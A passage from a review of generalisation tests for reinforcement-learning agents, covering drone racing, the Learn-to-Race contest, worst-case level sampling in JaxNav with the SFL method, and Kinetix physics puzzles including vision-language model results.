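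### A larger test with 40 tracks

The best-designed recent study, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same laboratory at the University of Zurich. The researchers tested each controller 25 times on each of 40 unseen tracks, with randomly shifted starting positions. People designed nine of the tracks, and the study's generator produced the other 31.

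The generator draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places evenly spaced gates along it, facing the direction of travel. It rejects tracks with gates too close together or too near the boundary. The drone trains on 96 tracks at once, and the program replaces a track when the drone's reward there stops changing. In one version, the probability of replacement is 1/(1 + 1000ρ²), where ρ is the rank correlation between time and the last 600 rewards. This probability is close to zero when the reward is steadily rising or falling and close to one when it is flat.

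The controller completed 69.8% of its attempts, compared with 2.4% for Environment as Policy and 0% for controllers trained on a single track. A version that sees the gates through a simulated camera completed 60.8%. The next table gives lap times in seconds on four human-designed tracks.

| Track | Trained on that track, simulated | Environment as Policy, simulated | New controller, simulated | New controller, real |
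|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.55 | 4.75 | 2.94 | 3.27 |
| Big S | 4.10 | 7.51 | 4.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 4.94 | 3.20 | 3.51 |
| Split S | 4.70 | Crashed | 5.14 | 5.28 |

On average, the new controller's simulated laps took 18% longer than those of the specialists trained on each track. Green and colleagues report 14.5% because they divide the difference by the new controller's time. Their specialists were about twice as fast as those in the 2025 study on tracks with the same names. If the tracks and drone settings match, Environment as Policy seemed close to specialist speed in 2025 mainly because the specialists it was compared with were slow.

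The comparison with Environment as Policy is flawed, though, because the 2.4% success rate that Green and colleagues report for it is doubtful. Its lap times in the 2026 table match those from 2025, when it completed Figure 8, Big S and Kidney every time. The 40-track suite includes those three tracks, so completing them every time would alone give it a success rate of 7.5%. Either the copy that Green and colleagues trained was worse than the original, or the shifted starting positions made it crash.

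The 69.8% success rate is also mostly an in-distribution result, since 31 of the 40 tracks came from the training generator. Green and colleagues do not report a separate success rate for the nine human-designed tracks. A controller could reach 69.8% while failing on all nine, although this one evidently flew at least four of them. The mix of test tracks also complicates their finding that the generator matters most. Replacing the generator with random gate placement halved the combined score for speed and success, while switching to new tracks when rewards flattened raised the score by only about 10% over keeping the same tracks throughout. Some of the generator's advantage must come from training on the kind of track that makes up most of the test.

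Green and colleagues also examined why the specialists fail elsewhere. They added one gate to Figure 8, on the path that a trained specialist already flew. The drone passed through the new gate and then crashed. Another specialist turned the wrong way at the first gate of an unseen track because its training track had begun with a turn that way. These specialists had apparently memorised a flight path instead of learning to fly through gates.

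An agent that handles one kind of novelty may still fail on another. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a drone learned to avoid randomly placed obstacles but failed on unseen track layouts. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) describes a controller for two-drone races that was trained on four tracks. On unseen tracks, it did only slightly worse than controllers trained for those tracks.

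### Learn-to-Race and its withheld circuit

*Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in a detailed simulator of full-sized racing cars. Entrants could train on a copy of the Thruxton circuit in England and validate on Anglesey in Wales. The organisers withheld a third track, North Road at Las Vegas Motor Speedway. People designed all three tracks, so the contest tests how agents perform on a withheld track, not whether training on generated levels transfers to human-designed ones.

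The ten best teams at Thruxton qualified for the Las Vegas stage. Each entry could keep learning during an hour of practice there, so the test was not strictly zero-shot transfer. The organisers then froze the controller and limited its inputs to camera images and the car's speed.

They ranked entries first by success rate, the share of track segments completed without an infraction. A car committed an infraction if two wheels left the track, it hit something or it got stuck, and it then restarted from a standstill at the next segment. Teams with equal success rates were to be separated by

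speed / fastest team's speed + max(1 − infractions / median infractions, −1),

with infractions counted during practice. The formula cannot have worked as written, because most finalists had no recorded infractions. The median was therefore zero, and the formula divides by it. The published order follows speed among teams with equal success rates.

The table shows the eight teams with results for a single camera in both stages. All eight had completed every segment at Thruxton.

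| Team | Speed at Thruxton (km/h) | Success at Las Vegas | Speed at Las Vegas (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| lachlan_mares | 126 | 100% | 93 |
| matthew_howe | 102 | 100% | 85 |
| UniTeam | 105 | 100% | 73 |
| Werner_Duvaud | 152 | 100% | 45 |
| any_name | 81 | 100% | 30 |
| denis9 | 72 | 67% | 65 |
| TCS_Autoscape | 96 | 10% | 4 |
| xLab_UPenn | 116 | 0% | 31 |

The average success rate fell from 100% to 72%. Speeds on different circuits are not directly comparable, but the slowdown varied greatly between teams. The fastest team at Thruxton was 70% slower at Las Vegas, while matthew_howe was 16% slower. Some of this may be because teams could change their controllers between stages.

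Teams also learned more about the withheld track as they submitted repeated entries. These eight teams made 252 entries in the Las Vegas stage, between 6 and 45 each. The *Sonic* contest had avoided this problem by using separate levels for its final ranking.

The top results also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. The winner of the single-camera ranking used one neural network to find the road in the image and another to classify the section of track, then passed the results to conventional steering and speed controllers. The multi-camera winner combined road detection with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short path using a model of the car. Francis and colleagues conclude that training general agents by reinforcement learning remained an open problem. Learned controllers have since made considerable progress on it, at least in drone racing.

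### Speed against completion

Racing agents usually fail by crashing or leaving the track, whereas a maze agent fails by running out of time. Going faster leaves less room to correct a mistake, so an agent can raise its completion rate by slowing down. This makes a success rate hard to interpret without the agent's speed.

How a test combines completion and speed can decide which agent wins. Learn-to-Race ranks agents by completion and uses speed only to break ties. Green and colleagues instead divide success by fastest lap time and average the results, counting a crash as zero. Under their formula, a drone that completes 70% of its tracks in 4.2 seconds each scores 0.167, and so does one that completes all of them in 6 seconds. That may suit a race, but an operator who loses a drone in most crashes would prefer the slower drone.

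When Wang and colleagues increased the reward for progress towards the next gate, their drone flew faster with no significant loss of success over a wide range of settings. Green and colleagues, however, limited the thrust of Environment as Policy to help it complete unseen tracks. Reporting success at several speed limits would show how much safety drones lose as they fly faster.

### New geometry and new dynamics

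A new track changes the geometry of the task (where the gates or bends are) but normally not the dynamics (how the vehicle responds to commands). A drone that flies well on 40 new tracks may still crash with a heavier battery, because its weight was the same on all of them.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, kept one figure-eight track and changed the drone instead, using a 3-inch drone and a 5-inch drone with about twice the thrust for its weight. Controllers trained for one drone crashed in at most 2% of simulated runs on that drone, but in 99.8% to 100% of runs on the other. Varying the drone's physical parameters by up to 30% in training did not help, because the two drones differed by more than that. A controller trained on a range of parameters that covered both drones crashed in 5.4% of runs on the smaller and 1.2% on the larger.

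The same study shows why dynamics matter when a controller moves from simulation to a real vehicle. When trained without variation, the 3-inch controller passed 46 gates in a 12-second simulated flight but only five to seven on the same track in reality. When trained with 10% variation, it passed 38 or 39 real gates. The general controller passed 31, so coping with a wider range of drones made it slower.

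Results on real cars are similar. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, randomised the dynamics in simulation, and their controller beat expert human drivers on a real one-tenth-scale car without retraining. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, fitted their simulator closely to a car of the same scale, but none of the controllers they trained in it worked on the real car.

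Siegert and colleagues trained a car on four real tracks, then moved it to a fifth with a new layout and 30% to 39% less friction. After 15 more minutes of training on the new track, the car averaged 10.44 seconds a lap, against 10.97 for the better of two conventional controllers. This shows fast adaptation, not zero-shot transfer. Because the layout and friction changed together, it is unclear which made the task harder.

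The Zurich group's successful real flights also avoided one large source of error, because a motion-capture system gave the drone its exact position. The flights therefore tested control on new tracks but not the ability to find the gates with a camera. To separate the remaining sources of error, researchers could fly one controller on familiar and unseen tracks, first with the original drone and then with added weight. If the weight caused crashes even on the familiar tracks, training on more varied track layouts would be unlikely to fix the problem.

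## Robot navigation: sampled worst-case levels instead of hand-designed ones

Test sets of eight mazes, 20 circuits or six drone tracks are small and hand-picked. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) propose generating thousands of random levels instead and scoring each agent on the ones it handles worst. They developed the test alongside SFL (Sampling for Learnability), a training method that favours levels the agent solves only some of the time. Their main environment is JaxNav, in which a simulated wheeled robot must drive to a goal without hitting walls.

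### The objection to hand-designed levels

One of Rutherford and colleagues' two complaints is that hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so an agent's score on them does not represent its general performance. The eight mazes in the 2021 study were not sampled from a larger population, so an agent's average score on them does not estimate its performance on other mazes. Including a rotated copy of the labyrinth changed every method's average, even though the agents were the same.

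The other complaint is that hand-designed levels do not test a central claim of unsupervised environment design, that the agents it trains can cope with the worst solvable levels. This claim rests on the minimax-regret guarantee, which concerns the level on which an agent does worst.

This second complaint applies more to good results than to bad ones. An agent's worst-case regret is at least as high as its regret on any level in the level space, including hand-designed ones. High regret on one hand-designed level therefore shows that the worst case is bad, but low regret on a whole suite doesn't rule out high regret on other levels.

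### How the sampled test works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels, all of them solvable.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level and record its success rate.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. If α is 1, this means 100 levels.
4. Run the agent again on the selected levels and report its mean success rate there.

Rutherford and colleagues repeat this for every seed and average the results. The score approximates the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the agent's success. When α is 100, it is the mean success over all levels.

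Smaller values of α show differences between agents that don't appear in the mean. Suppose one agent succeeds in 99% of its attempts on every level, while another always succeeds on 99% of the levels and never on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean success rate of 0.99, but at α = 1% the first scores 0.99 and the second scores 0.

The test depends on removing unsolvable levels, which would otherwise fill the worst group and pull every agent's score towards zero. Rutherford and colleagues count a level as solvable if the goal can be reached, but do not name the algorithm they use to check. The usual method on a grid is a flood fill, which marks the starting tile, then repeatedly marks every free tile next to a marked one until none are left. The level is solvable if the goal ends up marked.

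In JaxNav, each grid cell is 1 m wide and the robot is 0.5 m wide, so it fits through any corridor of free cells. The check is weaker when several robots share a map, because it covers each robot's path separately. Two robots that meet head-on in a corridor one cell wide have no clearance to pass each other, even though each could reach its goal alone. Some levels that pass the check may therefore be impossible for the group to complete.

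### Why the agent needs a second run

An agent can fail repeatedly on a level through bad luck. If researchers rank and score levels on the same episodes, they select the unlucky results and report them as the agent's true performance.

The size of this error follows from the binomial distribution. If the agent's true success rate is exactly 0.5 on each of 2,000 levels and it runs four episodes per level, the probability of k successes on a given level is C(4, k)/16, where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of four.

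| Successes in four episodes | Measured success rate | Probability | Expected number of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6/16 | 750 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4/16 | 500 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1/16 | 125 |

The worst quarter contains 500 levels. These are the 125 with no successes and 375 of those with one, so their mean is

(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.1875.

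*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the same figure, rounded to 0.19, in a benchmark of simulated four-legged robots. The agent appears to have a serious weakness on a quarter of the levels, although it is equally good on all of them. On a second run, its expected score on those 500 levels is 0.5, because the earlier bad luck doesn't affect the new episodes.

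Running more episodes reduces the error, but selecting a smaller share of levels increases it. With ten episodes per level, as in the JaxNav study, the worst quarter would score 0.30 without a second run. The worst 1% would score 0.09, since about ten of the 100 selected levels would have no successes and the other 90 would have one. The error would also distort comparisons between agents, because ranking and scoring levels on the same episodes would lower the scores of agents whose results vary between episodes on the same level, but not of agents that always succeed or always fail on a given level.

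The second run removes this bias but leaves a smaller one in the opposite direction. The true CVaR is the lowest mean that any group of levels of that size can have. A noisy ranking includes some levels that are not among the worst, so on average the second score is at least as high as the true one. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 0.4 on half the levels and 0.6 on the rest, so the true score for the worst quarter is 0.40. With four episodes per level, scoring on the ranking run gives 0.17 and scoring on a fresh run gives 0.45.

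Gilewicz and colleagues use a variant called cross-fitting. They run two sets of four episodes on every level, rank the levels on one set and score them on the other, then swap the sets and repeat. This uses every episode for both ranking and scoring, although each ranking is still based on only four.

### The robot and its training levels

JaxNav is closer to a real robot's task than the grid mazes. The robot moves continuously instead of tile by tile, within speed and acceleration limits. It senses walls with a simulated LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances up to 6 m in all directions. It also observes its own velocity and the direction of the goal. The map measures 11 by 11 m, and walls may fill up to 60% of it. The robot receives 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also receives smaller rewards for approaching the goal and penalties for delay and for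 driving too close to a wall.

In this environment, Rutherford and colleagues examined the two regret estimates used by PLR and ACCEL, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo. If a level is solvable and the agent can only succeed or fail, the agent's regret is roughly 1 − p, where p is its success rate, so an accurate estimate should fall as p rises.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best agent that PLR had trained with maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate p, whereas regret should fall. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), the score that SFL uses, but varied so much that it also gave priority to levels the agent had already mastered. Both estimates depend on the agent's predictions of its future reward, which the researchers suspect are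 poor because the agent sees so little of the map.

This analysis used a single trained agent, but the levels that the methods stored during training suggest the same conclusion. The next table gives averages over training and three seeds. The maximum value of p(1 − p) is 0.25.

| Levels | Mean p(1 − p) | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
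| Stored by PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Stored by ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All random levels sampled by SFL | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

PLR and ACCEL mostly replayed levels that their agents could already solve. The row for random levels helps explain why selection matters. The mean success rate is 0.69, but the median is 0.99 and the mean p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the agent almost always succeeded on most of these levels and almost always failed on most of the others. Many of the failures were presumably on unsolvable levels. If a useful level has a p(1 − p) of about 0.2, only around one random level in 20 is useful.

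### Sampling for Learnability

SFL finds those levels by testing the agent on a large random sample. For JaxNav, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current agent for 2,000 steps on each.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for every level and keep the 100 with the highest values.
3. Train the agent on levels drawn from those 100 for 50 rounds, then return to the first step.

In the grid mazes, SFL sampled 25,000 levels and kept 1,000, and half of the training levels were new random ones.

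Rutherford and colleagues took the formula p(1 − p), which they call learnability, from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. Here p is the chance that an episode produces a success the agent can learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Their product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. It is also the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

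Like maximum Monte Carlo, SFL fails to prioritize solvable levels on which the agent never succeeds. These levels have the highest possible regret but zero learnability, so SFL has no minimax-regret guarantee, although it was evaluated with a worst-case test. It can still improve worst-case performance indirectly if practice on levels the agent solves about half the time helps it start solving harder ones, which SFL then begins to select too.

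To test whether the problem was regret itself or the estimates of it, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle that used information unavailable in a normal training run. It sampled only solvable levels, scored them by 1 − p, and matched SFL on single-robot JaxNav. It performed poorly when it could also sample unsolvable levels, because those always have the highest 1 − p. Regret therefore seems to be a good guide when researchers can calculate it. PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo.

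Excluding levels that the agent always or never solves explains only part of SFL's advantage. A version that scored all other levels equally still beat the regret-based methods on JaxNav, but did worse than SFL. Another version excluded the same levels but gave the rest higher scores the more often the agent solved them, and it did significantly worse on JaxNav. Moving the peak of the learnability curve from p = 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better, but moving it to 0.99 worked badly.

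Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, later extended the score beyond success and failure by replacing p(1 − p) with the variance of the agent's returns on a level, which applies to any deterministic environment. They also proved that a regret-based version of their method converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof does not cover learnability, because the agent and the level selector no longer play a zero-sum game when learnability is the score. Foster and Foerster (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, applied SFL to language models learning to solve maths problems. The models answered many training questions correctly in every attempt or in none, so those questions provided no useful training signal.

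### What the two kinds of test found

Rutherford and colleagues still used hand-designed levels alongside the sampled ones. They compared SFL with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in four settings. One of these, XLand-Minigrid, is a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task. ACCEL does not apply there because the tasks come from a fixed database.

| Setting | Seeds | Sampled levels | Separate test set |
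|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | SFL led on the worst levels | Hand-designed maps; only the oracle matched SFL on both tests |
| JaxNav, four robots in training | 5 | SFL led on 100 random maps | SFL led on hand-designed maps with 1, 2, 4 or 10 robots |
| Minigrid mazes | 10 | SFL led on the worst levels | Most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | SFL led on the worst tasks | SFL led on held-out tasks from the database |

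With one robot, all the methods solved the vast majority of levels at α = 100%, with similar success rates. Their success rates differed only on the worst levels, where SFL's was the highest over a wide range of α. An ordinary in-distribution test would not have shown most of this difference.

CVaR curves do not show whether two agents fail on the same levels, because each agent's curve covers its own worst levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared SFL with every other method level by level, averaging success rates over seeds. Most levels were solved by both methods. Among the rest, SFL did better on more levels than the other method did, so its lead did not come from doing worse on some levels in exchange for doing better on others.

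The comparison looks fair for one robot. SFL does extra runs on random levels, but its training took only about 46 minutes, compared with about 42 for ACCEL, and the researchers gave SFL fewer updates to compensate. They also tuned SFL less, using 60 training runs, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. With four robots, they matched the number of updates but not the computing time. An SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18 on the same type of graphics card, so some of SFL's lead there may come from extra computation.

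The Minigrid result has two possible explanations. The hand-designed mazes may have been too few or too easy to reveal that SFL's agents were more robust, or SFL may have made its agents better at difficult random mazes but not at spirals and rooms. Rutherford and colleagues favour the first explanation, but the experiment cannot rule out the second. The JaxNav result is stronger evidence for SFL because SFL had an advantage on both kinds of level.

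### Whether random levels are less arbitrary

The sampled levels come from the generator that produced the training levels, but unsolvable ones are removed. The test is therefore in-distribution and focuses on the small share of levels with the worst results. It measures how an agent copes with unusually hard examples of a familiar kind.

Researchers also chose that generator. In JaxNav, it places walls at random on an 11-by-11 m map and lets them fill at most 60% of the area. The sampled levels represent this distribution accurately, but they don't represent warehouses or offices, where walls form aisles and rooms. "General performance" is well defined only once someone specifies which levels count and how often each occurs.

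This choice can affect the conclusion. In the study's appendix, Rutherford and colleagues repeated the test with the limit on walls halved, to 30% of the area in JaxNav and 30 blocks in Minigrid. SFL kept its lead in JaxNav but lost it in Minigrid, where the methods performed very similarly. The robust versions of PLR and ACCEL, which learn only from replayed levels, did slightly better there at low values of α.

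Random sampling still has an advantage over choosing levels by hand, because once the generator is fixed, nobody can favour a method by including a particular level. Researchers can also easily draw one sample for tuning and a fresh one for the final test. The hand-designed suites are too small to split this way without losing much of the test. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tuned PACE on the same 12 mazes that they used to compare it with other methods.

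### Failures that only one of the tests can detect

Suppose an agent always fails on 0.5% of random levels, perhaps because it clips the wall whenever two sharp turns come close together. A sample of 10,000 should contain about 50 such levels, and the agent's score at α = 0.5% would be close to zero. A suite of eight mazes might include no such level, and even if it did, researchers could not tell from the suite how common the problem was.

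Suppose an agent can handle scattered blocks but gets lost in any maze divided into rooms. The Four Rooms maze needs about 21 blocks in a grid of 169 tiles. There are about 3 × 10^26 ways to place 21 blocks, and only 6^4 = 1,296 of them form a central cross with one doorway in each of its four arms. The chance that 10,000 random mazes with 21 blocks include any of these is about 4 × 10^−20. The agent could therefore score perfectly at every value of α and still fail on every Four Rooms maze.

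The sampled test can miss rare failures, even ones unrelated to structure. If an agent fails on one random level in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 levels has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of containing none of those failures. Rutherford and colleagues call their procedure adversarial, but it does not search for levels that defeat the agent. A program that edited the worst sampled levels to make them harder for the agent, much as ACCEL edits training levels, might find failures that random sampling would miss. This would test a worst-case claim more directly, but it would no longer estimate how often failures occur.

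Hand-designed levels can also help locate a weakness, because the designer can change one feature and keep the others fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) tested agents on hand-designed grid problems that combine a layout with a task. In what appears to be a single maze layout, a version of Robust PLR solved the problem with a red key in 62% of attempts, but the problems with a red ball and a red square in only 2% each, so the layout alone cannot explain the gap. With random levels, researchers would have to look through the worst ones for a common cause.

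The tests detect different failures, so the best method on one may not be the best on another. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated five walking robots, and for three of them the best method on random terrain was not the best on held-out structured terrain. A developer who expects the robot to encounter buildings, or does not know what it will encounter, therefore needs both sampled levels and levels with structure that the generator does not produce.

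Researchers could combine the two approaches by sampling levels from a second generator that the agent never trains on, such as PerfectMaze. Running the four-step procedure on 10,000 PerfectMaze levels would measure an agent's worst results on a kind of maze that random block placement almost never produces. Someone would still have to choose which structures to generate.

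## Kinetix: 74 hand-designed physics puzzles

In the mazes, race tracks and robot maps, the layout changed from level to level, but the agent kept the same body and controls. In Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles, the machine that the agent controls changes too, so it might be a car in one level and a walking robot in the next. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on random Kinetix puzzles and tested them on 74 hand-designed ones. They also let some agents practise on the test levels, and results after that practice do not measure zero-shot transfer.

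### How a level works

Every level contains circles and convex polygons that move and collide under simulated gravity. Joints connect some of the shapes, motors can turn some of the joints, and thrusters push on shapes. At each step, the agent sets every motor to forwards, backwards or off, and every thruster to on or off. It observes the position, speed, mass and other properties of every object, so unlike a maze agent, it does not need to explore or remember.

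The goal in every level is to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red. The agent receives 1 point if it succeeds and loses 1 point if the green shape touches a red one, and either event ends the episode. At each step it also receives κ × (d_t − d_{t+1}), where d_t is the distance between the green and blue shapes at step t and κ is a small constant. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up to κ × (starting distance − final distance), so only net progress counts. But the agent loses points as soon as the green shape moves away from the blue one and recovers them only if it comes back, which makes levels that need a run-up hard to learn.

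### The random generator

The generator starts with a floor, a ceiling and two walls. It adds shapes one at a time, either loose or joined to an existing shape, and tries to avoid overlaps. Every level has exactly one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. The generator then runs the level with all motors and thrusters off. If the green shape still reaches the blue one, for instance by falling onto it, the generator discards the level.

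When Matthews and colleagues removed this filter in an experiment on medium-sized levels, agents trained with SFL scored about the same, probably because SFL already skips most trivial levels.

Unsolvable levels are a bigger problem. A flood fill can identify them in a grid maze, but Matthews and colleagues consider identifying them largely intractable in physics puzzles. They rely on SFL, which gives no priority to levels the agent never solves. However, SFL chose only half of the training levels, and the other half came straight from the generator, so unsolvable levels still took up some of the training.

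The levels come in three sizes, which set the maximum number of objects. The last column gives the number of hand-designed levels of each size, as listed in *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025), which later tested vision-language models on them.

| Size | Polygons | Circles | Joints | Thrusters | Hand-designed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
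| Large | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 40 |

The polygon counts appear to include the floor, ceiling and walls. If so, a small level has at most three other shapes.

### The hand-designed levels

Some of the 74 levels imitate well-known control tasks. Seven recreate tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, such as making a robot walk, hop or swim. Others are based on OpenAI Gym tasks, such as Lunar Lander. Matthews and colleagues invented the rest, including Pinball, Lorry and Catapult. Together, the levels test fine motor control, navigation, planning and physical reasoning.

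Three examples show the range:

- In Half-Cheetah, the agent has to coordinate the joints of a two-legged robot to make it run.
- In Lunar Lander, it has to steer a falling craft with thrusters.
- In Car-Ramp, it has to drive a car away from the goal first, to gain enough speed to jump a gap.

Matthews and colleagues state that the generator could in principle produce all 74 levels. The levels are therefore out-of-distribution only in the sense that Four Rooms is, unlike the Formula 1 circuits.

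The study does not estimate how often the generator produces anything similar, but the more elaborate machines must be very rare. Suppose a level works only if 15 of its numbers, such as limb lengths and joint positions, each fall within the right fifth of their range. If the generator draws these numbers independently, about one random level in 30 billion would work (0.2^15). The agents trained on tens of millions of levels, so they would almost certainly never have seen such a machine, although they would have practised with parts of it, such as a motorised wheel or a hinged limb.

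### Zero-shot results

Matthews and colleagues trained separate agents on small, medium and large random levels, using SFL for 5 billion steps with five seeds per size. They tested each agent on the hand-designed levels of its own size and published the solve rates as learning curves instead of final figures. On small levels, the agents soon outperformed a random policy and eventually solved most of the test levels. The solve rate was lower on medium levels, though the agents still solved several. On large levels, the solve rate rose slowly and unevenly.

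Domain randomisation did worse than SFL at every level size, and worse than acting at random on large levels. PLR and ACCEL were not significantly better than domain randomisation on medium or large levels. This agrees with the JaxNav results, where both methods mostly replayed levels that their agents could already solve.

A solve rate on these levels means little without the solve rate of random actions for comparison. In Xu and colleagues' version of the test, random actions solved roughly a third of the small and medium levels and 7% to 11% of the large ones. Their agents acted less often than those of Matthews and colleagues, so these figures don't apply exactly to the earlier version, but an agent that solves 30% of the small levels may have learned nothing useful.

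The solve rate also rose steadily on fixed sets of 1,000 random levels, but it fell on some hand-designed levels as training went on. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the training levels may be biased. If so, this is overfitting to the generator, as in Frogs.

Kinetix tested whether an agent had learned to steer unfamiliar machines by putting a machine in the middle of a level and fixing the blue shape near the ceiling, at a random horizontal position. The blue shape was out of reach, so the best the agent could do was move the machine directly underneath it. The agent had 64 steps to get into position, and the test recorded the machine's position over the next 64. An agent trained on medium levels followed the blue shape closely with a hand-designed car and a thruster-driven craft, and less closely with a snake. With 2,000 randomly generated machines of three shapes each, the correlation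 between the horizontal positions of the machine and the blue shape was positive but weaker than with the hand-designed machines.

A likely reason for that last result is that people design cars to move, whereas many random machines can barely move. Similarity to training cannot explain it, because random machines resemble the training levels more than a car does. So human-designed levels are not always harder than generated ones.

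### Practising on the test levels

In a second experiment, Matthews and colleagues took the agent trained on medium random levels and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy on each of the 40 large hand-designed levels. They compared each copy with a new agent trained only on that level. The pre-trained copies generally learned faster and did better. On hard versions of the hopping and walking tasks, they learned to complete the level competently, while the new agents could not do so consistently. On one level, Thruster-Large-Obstacles, pre-training slowed learning.

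The most striking case was Car-Ramp, where agents trained from scratch for 1 billion steps never reached the target. An episode lasts at most 256 steps, so each agent failed at least 3.9 million times. An agent pre-trained on large random levels solved Car-Ramp in about 5% of attempts before any training on it, and reliably after a little fine-tuning.

A 5% success rate is much better than zero because the agent learns from its successes. The main experiments ran 2,048 attempts in parallel, so the agent would succeed in about 100 of them. An agent that never succeeds learns only from the distance reward, which penalises the run-up it needs.

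The Car-Ramp result comes from only one pre-trained agent, and Matthews and colleagues saw this pattern on only 2 of the 74 levels. The pre-trained agent had also already trained for 5 billion steps, although that is only 125 million steps per level when spread over 40 levels. The new agents failed with one learning algorithm and one reward, and the study doesn't show whether they would also have failed without the distance reward.

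### What each result shows

A zero-shot solve rate measures what an agent can already do, whereas fast fine-tuning shows that its training gave it a useful starting point. An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. For example, the pre-trained agent could not solve the hard walking level zero-shot, but it learned the level after practice.

The zero-shot result matters more for robustness, because a robot that needs thousands of attempts to learn to cross a gap will fall into it many times before it learns. Fine-tuning results are more useful to a developer who can train an agent safely in simulation and wants to spend less time on each new task.

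Fine-tuning may also damage an agent's existing skills. In one run, Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, and its score on the medium hand-designed levels fell in the last phase. Anyone who fine-tunes an agent on one level would therefore have to retest it on the others before claiming it is still general.

Once an agent has practised on a test level, its score there no longer predicts how it will do on new levels. Using test levels only to choose between agents causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose ten saved versions of an agent each have a 50% chance of solving any small level, and a researcher runs each version once on the ten hand-designed small levels. If the results are independent, the best version will solve about 74% of the levels on average, although it is no better than the rest.

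Matthews and colleagues made a few choices using the hand-designed test levels. They set PLR and ACCEL aside after comparing them with domain randomisation on the medium and large levels. They also trained agents on all 74 levels to compare kinds of observations and actions, and cited the result in support of the kinds they had used. Because there were so few of these choices, their effect on the zero-shot scores is probably small.

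Robotics researchers have since used some of the levels for a different kind of benchmark. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, took ten existing Kinetix levels and added two. They trained six expert agents on each level, recorded a million steps of their play, and trained a controller to imitate them. They then tested the controller on the same level with random noise in its actions and delays of up to four steps. The solve rates therefore measure how well the controller handles noise and delay on levels it was trained on. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) and *Start Right, Arrive Right* (2026) use Kinetix in much the same way, so none of these four papers' scores are comparable with zero-shot results.

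### Vision-language models

Xu and colleagues ran 16 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on all 74 levels without training on Kinetix. At each turn, a model received the current image, the last five images and actions, and the resulting distances. It then output one number for each motor and thruster. In some runs the images had labels on the motors and thrusters, and in some the model also had to predict the effect of its action.

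The table gives average success rates with labelled images and no prediction.

| Levels | Random actions | OpenAI's o3 | Best of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 35.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% (Claude 4.0 Opus) |
| Medium | 40.3% | 40.3% | 43.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) |
| Large | 6.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% (o3) |
| All 74 | 21.4% | 26.9% | 26.9% (o3) |

The best models clearly beat random actions only on the ten small levels. On the medium and large levels, their lead is small enough to be due to chance. In the runs without labels, random actions solved 31.3% of the medium levels and 10.8% of the large ones, which differs from their scores in the runs with labels by 9 and 4 percentage points. Labels cannot affect a program that ignores the image, so these differences are due to chance. Since chance alone can produce differences this large, the data offer little support for Xu and colleagues'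 conclusion that labels can distract models on harder levels.

The set-up also limited the models because each action lasted for 16 simulation steps. A model could make at most 16 decisions per level, too few for the quick corrections that walking or hopping requires. But some errors were unrelated to speed. In one level, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted the effect of its first move, then repeated the move without accounting for the momentum it had gained, and hit an obstacle. All 16 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores may not reflect what newer models can do.

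### Training for a trillion steps

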